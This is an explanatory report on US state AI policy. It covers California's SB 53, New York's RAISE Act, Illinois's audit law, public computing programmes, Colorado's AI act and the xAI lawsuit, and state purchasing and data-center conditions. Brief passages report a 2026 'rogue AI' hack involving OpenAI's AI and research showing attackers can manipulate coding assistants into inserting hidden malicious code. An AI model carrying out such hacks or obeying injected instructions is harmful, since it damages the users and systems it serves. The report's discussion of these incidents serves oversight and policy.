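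California and Illinois require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers and to give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law.

### What Illinois's audits add

Without an audit, a state has little way of knowing whether a company follows its framework unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

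The auditor examines unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The law entitles Illinois officials to see the report only with the redactions that the company is permitted to make.

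These audits check whether a company kept its commitments, not whether its precautions are good enough. Suppose one company promises five specific tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and runs four of them. An auditor should record a deviation. Another company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and runs one test could pass, although it did less.

The company pays the auditor. Illinois bars the company from tying the payment to the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the company still chooses which auditor to hire the next year. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that, without further rules, the main deterrent to hiring a lenient auditor would be the uncertain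 prospect of a lawsuit after something goes wrong.

Bullock's argument depends on terms that the law leaves undefined. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Accountants have detailed standards for financial audits, but auditors of frontier developers have no comparable settled standard. An agency with rulemaking power could specify which records an auditor must examine, license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who do poor work. SB 315 does not explicitly give any Illinois agency this power. The attorney general could sue a company, arguing that a superficial review was not the audit the law requires, but a court would then decide what counts as adequate only after the review had taken place.

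Bullock's prediction may be too gloomy about the first few audits. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the method and any conflicts of interest, so outsiders will be able to spot some superficial work. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But a federal board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline them, and Illinois has no equivalent.

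Other states may take a different approach. In 2026, Virginia enacted SB 384, which directs a state commission to study a framework for independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a licensing system.

### When a state accepts a federal standard

Each law has a clause that could spare companies from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. The clause applies only if the state chooses to recognize a federal standard, whereas preemption does not need the state's consent.

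In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it follows that standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a developer that opted in.

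New York has nearly the same clause, but companies must send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. In both states, the federal standard would replace only the state's incident reporting rules, so companies would still have to publish and follow their frameworks.

Meeting a federal standard counts for more in Illinois than in California or New York, but the standard must meet stricter conditions. A company that meets a designated federal standard is treated as complying with the whole Illinois act. The standard must address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the act, and it must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal law that required only transparency and incident reports could therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither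 such a law nor one that would satisfy Illinois.

### The record since January 2026

Only California's law has been in force during 2026, so there is little evidence of how well the state laws work. Large developers have published frameworks, but their quality varies. Bullock criticizes xAI's "barebones" framework for describing the company's precautions only briefly and in general terms. Bullock still thinks that xAI is complying with SB 53, and that California has no realistic way to make it match its competitors. New York could use its rulemaking power to demand more, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could do this as well as the federal Department of Commerce.

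California has not made public the number of incident reports it has received. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, but it will omit any incident outside the law's definition, including an important one from 2026. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI, and that Senator Wiener considered the narrower law a mistake. The injury condition would explain this gap, since a loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

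California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty case under SB 53 by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, violations may be hard to detect, or investigations may still be private. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An attorney general might be able to seek several penalties for one continuing failure, but bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

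New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its new office opened registration on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

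Both states are also considering standards for the precautions themselves. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor will have to carry them out. In New York, a bill by State Senator Andrew Gounardes would require the state's office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. If the bill passed, a company could no longer comply by following a framework that committed it to almost nothing.

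## How do states widen access to AI through public programmes?

AI research needs more computing power than most universities can afford. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models.

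Research helps people who never pay for it, which is a better argument for a subsidy than high prices alone. *NAIRR at 2 years*, from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much university research, describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used federally provided computing to study AI coding assistants and found that attackers could manipulate the assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Everyone who uses these tools benefits from knowing this, but the researchers could not have charged them for it, and the companies selling the tools had little reason to publicize it.

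This argument is weaker for small firms, which can sell what they make. A state might still help them if it thinks expensive computing keeps good competitors out of the market.

### California's CalCompute

SB 53 provides for a consortium within California's Government Operations Agency to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, gives the consortium 14 unpaid members. The agency's secretary appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. Legislative leaders choose three from labor organizations and three from public-interest groups.

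CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" as well as staff to run it and train its users. This seems to rule out just buying researchers time on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

The consortium's report is due to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It must estimate the cost, suggest who should pay, and propose a process for choosing users and projects. The consortium then dissolves, and the legislature would have to find the money to build anything.

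In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that the legislature had not yet funded even the planning. One group sought donations through Manifund to write the report itself (*CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*). On 1 December, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) described a consortium preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. This suggests that either the planning money had arrived or researchers had started without it. Either way, CalCompute was still a plan more than a year after SB 53 became law.

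### New York's Empire AI

New York already has AI computers in operation through Empire AI, a consortium of ten institutions that includes the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University. The consortium has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

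The consortium is building in three phases:

- Alpha has run since October 2024 on equipment that the Simons Foundation, a charity, donated. It now has 192 GPUs.
- Beta, a $40 million system with 288 newer GPUs, came fully online in August 2026.
- Gamma will be the permanent center. Officials broke ground on 19 November 2026 and expect it to operate from late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026).

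Researchers buy GPU time in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. Columbia University's *Empire AI*, a guide for its staff, puts the yearly supply at 6.3 million units, with 700,000 for each institution. A Columbia project can request up to 2,000 units at first, enough to run eight Alpha GPUs for about ten days. At 50 cents a unit, the full 2,000 cost $1,000, and the university pays half. Researchers can ask for more during the year.

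Demand for Empire AI exceeds supply. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counted more than 500 researchers and 130 projects in December 2025. By August 2026, over 300 projects were waiting to use Beta. The State University of New York divides its share through a yearly competition. University at Buffalo staff tell unsuccessful applicants in *Empire AI Cluster Information* that there were "many more proposals than the system can support".

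Empire AI widens access mainly for researchers at its member institutions. The University at Buffalo's rules bar outside collaborators from the clusters, so a professor at a small private college cannot gain access by joining a Buffalo project. Giving each institution an equal share also favors some members over others. According to Columbia's figures, Columbia gets as many units as the City University of New York gets for its whole network of public colleges.

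### Utah's AI Factory

Utah, with about 3.5 million people, has a state hub open to a wider range of users. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes the Utah AI Factory, a supercomputer with 264 GPUs for the state's researchers, educators and "innovators". The state, the University of Utah, the Huntsman Family Foundation and two technology companies are sharing the $50 million cost over five years. In June 2026, the university expected the supercomputer to be fully operational that fall.

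Utah's machine gives the state about three times as many GPUs per resident as Empire AI gives New York, though most of New York's are faster. The university computing center that will run the machine already supports 20 to 25 classes a semester and offers free AI training. It plans to also help schools and industry. A small state can therefore build a useful hub, at least if it has a large research university and a wealthy local donor.

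### How much computing does each researcher get?

The federal counterpart is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers and teachers with government-funded supercomputers and with computing, software and AI models donated by companies. Applicants from universities and nonprofits anywhere in the country submit a proposal of up to three pages, which reviewers assess in rounds held about once a month (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, 2026). By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

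Hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that makes up most of Alpha, give a rough way to compare these programs. Utah's chips are a little better but are counted here as H100s. A year has 8,760 hours, and a well-run cluster might be busy for 90% of them, so Utah's 264 chips would supply about 2.1 million hours a year (264 × 8,760 × 0.9). Empire AI's 6.3 million units convert directly to H100 hours.

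NAIRR's supply is harder to pin down. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, from a research center at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity as equal to about 5,000 H100s, but researchers outside NAIRR also use many of those machines. The calculation therefore counts only two sources that have set aside hours for it:

- Two systems in Illinois provide 2.6 million hours a year, measured on an older chip, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That is about 1 million H100 hours if an H100 does the work of 2.5 older chips.
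- Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged 1 million H100 hours, according to NSF. The calculation assumes that researchers use them all in one year.

For a commercial comparison, xAI's first cluster in Memphis began with 100,000 H100 GPUs in 2024, and companies have since built larger clusters. The calculation assumes that 1,000 researchers share it.

| | H100 hours a year | Shared among | Average hours each |
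|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, Alpha and Beta | 6.3 million | 300 projects | 21,000 |
| Utah AI Factory | 2.1 million | 2,000 users, if everyone at the university's center used it | 1,000 |
| NAIRR, two sources only | 2 million | 360 teams and educators, the pilot's yearly average | 5,700 |
| Commercial cluster | 788 million | 1,000 researchers | 788,000 |

The commercial cluster could do a year of Empire AI's work in about three days. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so training a model at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours. That would take Empire AI 11 years, even if it did nothing else.

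State clusters can support research that needs relatively little computing power, such as training small models, adapting open ones and looking for their flaws, but they will not produce public rivals to the leading companies' models.

Even a modest cluster can run models that need more GPUs at once than a laboratory has. Four GPUs running all year would give a researcher about 31,500 GPU-hours, more than the average Empire AI project gets, but they could not run a model that needs 64 GPUs simultaneously.

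### Licenses and training

Most students need a chatbot and some guidance on using it well, rather than a supercomputer. In February 2025, the California State University system announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The initial 18-month contract cost about $17 million, or roughly $22 per person per year, when an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month.

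At that price, a university can close much of the gap between students who can afford a subscription and those who cannot. But the system pays for licenses whether or not people use them. If only a third of students and staff used them, the cost would be about $65 per user per year. Students could already use ChatGPT's free version, so the contract gave them a better tool rather than their first access to AI.

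Access to a chatbot does not necessarily improve learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but when they then took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

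Neither experiment tested a statewide license, and both used models that are now old. They still suggest that a state should spend some of its money on training teachers and adapting the tool to their courses. Companies will supply some training for free. In August 2025, Governor Newsom announced agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft to offer AI training in California's schools and public colleges. But a free course from a company may mostly teach students to use that company's products.

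Universities can also run models themselves. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reported in November that the University of California and the state's community colleges were discussing expanding their own AI systems while continuing to work with commercial providers. Expanding their own systems would make the institutions less dependent on one vendor's prices, but they would need staff to maintain them.

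### Can AI prescriptions help people without a doctor?

Utah is also trying to widen access by relaxing its rules. States license doctors and largely decide who may prescribe medicines. A 2024 Utah law created an office that can agree to soften or suspend state rules while a company tests an AI product.

Utah has let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026 it began a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. Beyond those 500 patients, a physician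 checks a weekly sample.

The renewal pilot can help a patient whose blood-pressure pills will run out before the next available appointment, but it does little for someone who has never had a doctor, because somebody must already have prescribed the medicine. The acne pilot reaches people without a doctor, but only for a condition that is rarely dangerous. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes gains nothing directly from either pilot, though both might free up some appointments. Patients also need money for the medicine and internet access, which federal broadband grants are meant to make easier to get.

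Extending the pilots to more serious conditions would help more people, but it would need better evidence of safety. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such mistake in the first 500 patients. A record of 500 patients without a serious mistake may be enough for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on heart medication.

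To show that the pilots widen access, Utah would have to publish how many users had no regular doctor or lived far from one. If most users could easily have seen a doctor, the pilots would be saving time for people who already had care. The pilots cost the state little, so a poor state could copy them more easily than it could copy Empire AI.

### Do poorer states fall behind?

Funding for computing research is already uneven across states. NSF has a program for states that have historically received little federal research money. Allen and Taufer found that leading research universities in those states spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million at their peers elsewhere.

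A new federal program might widen the gap. In July 2026, NSF offered about $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. It expects to make around ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) says the money will pay for support staff, coordination and training, while the states and their partners must pay for all the computing. Applicants must show that they have the machines or are acquiring them, and NSF expects to give larger awards to hubs with more resources and users.

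New York and Utah can meet these conditions much more easily than a state with no cluster and no rich donor. A matching grant would also favor rich states, but it would at least cover part of the cost of the machines. NSF softens the conditions by letting states apply together as a region, offering planning grants, and requiring hubs to explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges.

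The White House argues that regional partners can raise more for the program than the federal government could alone. In NSF's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says these partners will pool their money because they share in the benefits of discovery. New York's experience partly supports this, since Empire AI has five times the funding of the whole hub program. But the program's $100 million is a federal budget choice. Congress could afford much more, and states without donors would gain the most from the extra money.

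National programmes are fairer in who can apply, because a researcher in Louisiana can use NAIRR without waiting for Louisiana to build a cluster. But between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the leading research universities made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Those universities have more researchers who need large machines, and more staff to help write proposals and get software running. NAIRR has begun offering small start-up allocations with a decision within two weeks, which should help newcomers.

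It is less certain whether national provision would be cheaper. Utah's $50 million comes to about $4.80 per GPU hour over five years if the machine is busy 90% of the time. Specialist cloud companies rented out similar chips for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, although Utah's budget may also cover storage, staff and training. A national buyer could negotiate larger discounts and fill idle hours with users from across the country. But it could also lose suppliers, as NAIRR did. Three of its cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, had paused their contributions by January 2026.

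Reversing NSF's division of costs would probably be fairer. The federal government would buy machines that researchers in every state could use, and states would pay for the staff who help local colleges use them. Some local donors might give less to a national machine than to one in their own state, so Congress would have to replace at least part of the lost donations.

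## What can states demand of AI companies in the name of fairness and access?

Besides spending public money, a state can put obligations on companies by passing a law or by attaching conditions to something a company wants from the state.

| Lever | What the state gives | What it can ask for | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Nothing | Notices, explanations, human review, care to prevent discrimination | Change or relabel the product so that the law does not cover it, or stop serving the state |
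| Purchasing contract | A paying customer | Testing, disclosure, accessibility for disabled users | Decline to bid |
| Data-center deal | A tax exemption, a permit or a grid connection | Investment, jobs, payment for new power lines, possibly computing time | Build in another state, or generate its own power |

Conditions are usually easier to defend in court than laws because they bind only the companies that agree to them, while a law applies to every company it covers.

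### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado tried the most ambitious set of direct duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that made or substantially influenced decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, disability or a similar characteristic.

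The word "impact" caused much of the later trouble. Hiring software can apply the same criteria to everyone and still reject one group far more often than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it can be illegal even if nobody intended it.

Under the act, a hospital that used software to rank nurses would have had to run a program to manage the risks, assess the software's effects and check each year for discrimination. If it found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A hospital that followed all the act's specific provisions would have been legally presumed to have used reasonable care.

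*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, both warned about state-by-state regulation. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 but could not agree on how to change it.

### The equal protection challenge

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court. It claimed that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to National Law Review.

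The department relied only on equal protection, which had a procedural advantage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case as of right if the US attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from treating people differently by race without an extremely strong reason. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to an exemption for promoting diversity. In the complaint, the department argued that the duty compelled discrimination because AI outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and a company that fears liability will take race or sex into account to adjust its system until the differences disappear. It also argued that the act authorized discrimination by exempting AI whose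 sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Colorado had a good answer to the argument about compulsion, because a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. Suppose a bank finds that its software rejects far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar repayment records, and traces the gap to ZIP codes. Adding points to every Black applicant's score would be racial discrimination, but the bank could instead remove ZIP codes from the formula for everyone. The act required reasonable care rather than equal results, and the bank could show that care by changing the formula.

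Supreme Court precedent gives this answer some support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results, but it accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Federal employment law has recognized disparate-impact claims since 1971, and the Court has never held them unconstitutional. The Justice Department's argument would endanger that federal law as well as Colorado's. The current Court might still accept the argument, since it has become more hostile to any official use of race.

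The exemption was harder to defend. Colorado could argue that it only left some outreach tools out of this act, and that other laws still prohibited employers from turning away white applicants. But the exemption made the act's protection depend on the purpose of the discrimination, and courts examine racial distinctions of that kind very strictly. Even so, a court could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

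### What Colorado kept

No court decided the question before Colorado changed the law. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 a week after the Justice Department joined the suit and passed it 11 days later, 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but legislators had been trying to revise the 2024 act since its passage. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

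| | SB 24-205, which never took effect | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but older discrimination law still applies |
| What developers tell deployers | Information about the system, including what deployers need to assess its impact | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits, instructions for human review, and later material changes |
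| Deployers' checks for bias | Risk program, impact assessment and yearly review | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice that AI is involved | Required | Required, though a prominent link or posted notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and of the AI's role, within 30 days |
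| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by someone trained who can override the decision |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that fixed violations and followed a recognized risk framework | 60 days where a fix is possible, until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |

The 2024 act would have required the hospital to look for bias itself, whereas under the new act a rejected nurse has to ask for a review. The review might show that the software had the wrong employment dates, but it would be unlikely to show that the software rejects women more often than men. Discovering that would require data on many applicants, which the new act does not require anyone to compile.

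Older discrimination law gives companies some reason to keep checking for discrimination. The new act strengthens this incentive by voiding contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to another company. For example, a software vendor cannot require a hospital to pay for discrimination the vendor caused.

The act leaves several ways to avoid its duties. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can avoid them by not marketing the chatbot for decisions about jobs, housing and the like, and by forbidding such uses in its usage policy. A landlord who used the chatbot to choose tenants anyway would probably still have duties, because the exclusion does not apply when someone intends to use the technology for such a decision. But the landlord might say the chatbot only summarized the applications, which the act allows.

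New York City's experience suggests that many employers will decide a law of this kind does not apply to them. Since 2023, the city has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers could not tell, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools.

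Colorado's attorney general can reduce this discretion by writing rules on when AI has materially influenced a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower presumption of material influence on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The state has few people to enforce the rules. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

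### Can Colorado enforce the new act?

Colorado Attorney General Weiser may be unable to enforce SB 26-189 for months after it takes effect. On 27 April 2026, at the parties' request, a federal magistrate judge barred him from starting any investigation or enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reproduces, also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189.

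xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules to implement the act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the deadline for those rules as 1 January 2027. The docket showed no request from xAI by 16 November 2026.

Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 31 December. xAI would have until 28 January to file. If the judge refused on 30 April to block the act, the attorney general could pursue violations that occurred after 14 May, because the order bars enforcement against violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. The attorney general could never pursue an employer for failing to explain a rejection in February.

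Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to any one company. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties.

xAI now has a weaker case. National Law Review considers many of its claims moot, because the new act no longer contains the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The diversity exemption has gone too, so the Justice Department would need a new equal protection argument. xAI could still attack the required disclosures as compelled speech, or argue that phrases such as "commercially reasonable" are too vague. It would also have to show that the act harms it, which may be difficult if it can keep Grok outside the act by changing its marketing and usage policy.

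Federal pressure also comes from the FTC. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency's July proposal included a warning to companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws. That warning seems to matter less for Colorado's new act, since a company can send a notice or arrange a human review without changing its AI's outputs.

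### Do duties raise prices or drive services away?

Companies may respond to legal duties by charging more or leaving the state. *Colorado Act Legislation*, from the law firm Taft, reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 act would cause companies to avoid Colorado. This can't be tested directly because the act never took effect. Crenshaw also complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair, though state law lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication.

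Companies sometimes withhold products from a state because of its laws. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires consent before a company collects someone's face scan. Sony has not sold its Aibo robot dog there, and Google has not offered its doorbell cameras' face-recognition feature to Illinois users. The law lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, which can add up to enormous sums for a popular product. Colorado's act creates no such right, so it should drive away fewer services but also deter fewer violations.

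The effect on prices probably depends on the size of the company. Suppose a landlord uses AI to screen 1,000 applicants a year and rejects 300. If 30 ask for a human review, and each review takes half an hour of a $40-an-hour employee's time, the reviews cost $600, or 60 cents per applicant. If the landlord also pays $20,000 for legal advice and new software, that adds $20 per applicant in the first year. A national company that spent $200,000 on the same things but screened a million applicants would add only 20 cents per applicant. Colorado could reduce the burden on small firms by publishing standard notices that they could use without hiring a lawyer.

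### Conditions in state purchasing

A state that buys AI can set terms in the contract. Under a 2020 Washington State statute, agencies must require any company that supplies them with facial recognition to provide a technical means for independent testing. The tests can cover accuracy and unfair differences in performance between groups, including by skin tone, gender, age and disability. If they reveal material unfair differences, the company has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them.

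Under these terms, independent testers can look for a pattern across thousands of faces without waiting for anyone to complain, which addresses a problem that Colorado's new act does not. But Washington's law neither requires anyone to run the tests nor funds them. A state that wants results would have to pay a university or a testing company to run them.

A company bidding for a California state contract must disclose any generative AI in its product, and the state warns that failing to do so may void the contract. Companies that sell information technology to the state must also agree to respond to and resolve complaints about the accessibility of their products to disabled people.

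Any company can avoid a state's contract terms by not selling to the state. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users would lose little by doing so, but governments are almost the only customers for software that decides welfare claims. States therefore have the most bargaining power over makers of specialized products, which the people affected often cannot opt out of. They have less over developers of general chatbots, and none when public employees use free versions without a contract.

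### Tax breaks and electricity for data centers

More than 30 states offer tax breaks for data centers. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state's legislative audit commission put the exemption's value at $928 million for the 2023 fiscal year in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). To qualify, a company generally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs paying at least one and a half times the local average wage. The exemption had no conditions on what the computers were for or who could use them.

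The $928 million in tax that Virginia gave up through its data center exemption would buy everyone in the state nearly five years of ChatGPT, at the $22 per person that California State University paid for one year. The state could not have collected all of that money by ending the exemption, because some data centers would have gone elsewhere. The commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would not have happened in Virginia without the exemption. If so, ending it would have raised closer to $93 million, and Virginia's counties would have lost property tax from the data centers that went elsewhere.

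Someone must pay for new power plants and lines even if the data center they were built for uses less power than planned or closes early. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that puts more of this risk on the data center. A new data center that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years including a start-up period. If it reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40, it pays for 85. It must also show that it can afford these payments, and it must pay a fee if it cancels.

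After Ohio approved the tariff, requests to connect data centers to AEP Ohio's grid fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the lost requests were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places for a project they will build only once. The tariff was partly meant to discourage such requests, though it may also have driven investment away.

Other states may have to consider similar rules. On 16 September 2026, the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need (Associated Press, *House Passes Bill Aimed at Addressing Impact of Data Centers*, 2026). Regulators could still reject the standard, according to Gold's *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026), because under current law Congress cannot force federal standards on states when they set electricity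 rates. In Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026), analysts said that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections.

Local governments often have separate authority through building permits, and can ask for limits on noise and water use. A company that dislikes the terms can try to build in another county. It can also avoid some electricity charges by generating its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, though this can expose nearby residents to more pollution.

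### Which conditions widen access to AI?

Most of these conditions protect people from AI's side effects. Ohio's tariff protects other customers from higher electricity bills, and Colorado's act helps people whom software has rejected. The act also requires companies to make notices accessible to disabled people and those with limited English, but even that gives them access to an explanation rather than to AI.

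Purchasing terms can widen access directly. If a public university buys a chatbot for its students, an accessibility term can determine whether a blind student is able to use it. Making the product work with a screen reader is mostly a one-time cost, so the company's other customers may benefit too.

States could use data-center deals to widen access to computing more than they do now. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a 100-megawatt data center can run 50,000 of them. A state that asked for 1% of the computing time in return for a tax exemption would get the equivalent of 500 chips, slightly more than the 480 in Empire AI's first two systems. Many data-center owners rent space to other companies and own no chips, so a cash payment into a fund for researchers' computing might be more practical.

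A company can serve its customers from a data center in any state, so if Virginia asked for 1% and Ohio asked for nothing, some companies would choose Ohio. The two states could agree to ask for the same share, but a third state would then have a reason to offer better terms.

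## How far can a state law reach beyond the state's borders?

A state rule on AI development can affect work done almost entirely in other states. Federal courts may block such a rule, usually under the dormant Commerce Clause. Challengers can argue that the rule discriminates against outsiders, burdens interstate trade too heavily, or controls conduct wholly outside the state. A company may also object that a duty to publish information violates its freedom of speech.

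### Discrimination against outsiders

The ban on discrimination is the least disputed part of the doctrine. A state may not protect local businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors. In 1935, the Supreme Court refused to enforce New York laws that kept out milk from other states unless the dealer had paid the farmer New York's minimum price. The laws stopped farmers with lower costs from competing on price. A state can defend a discriminatory law only if it shows that no nondiscriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

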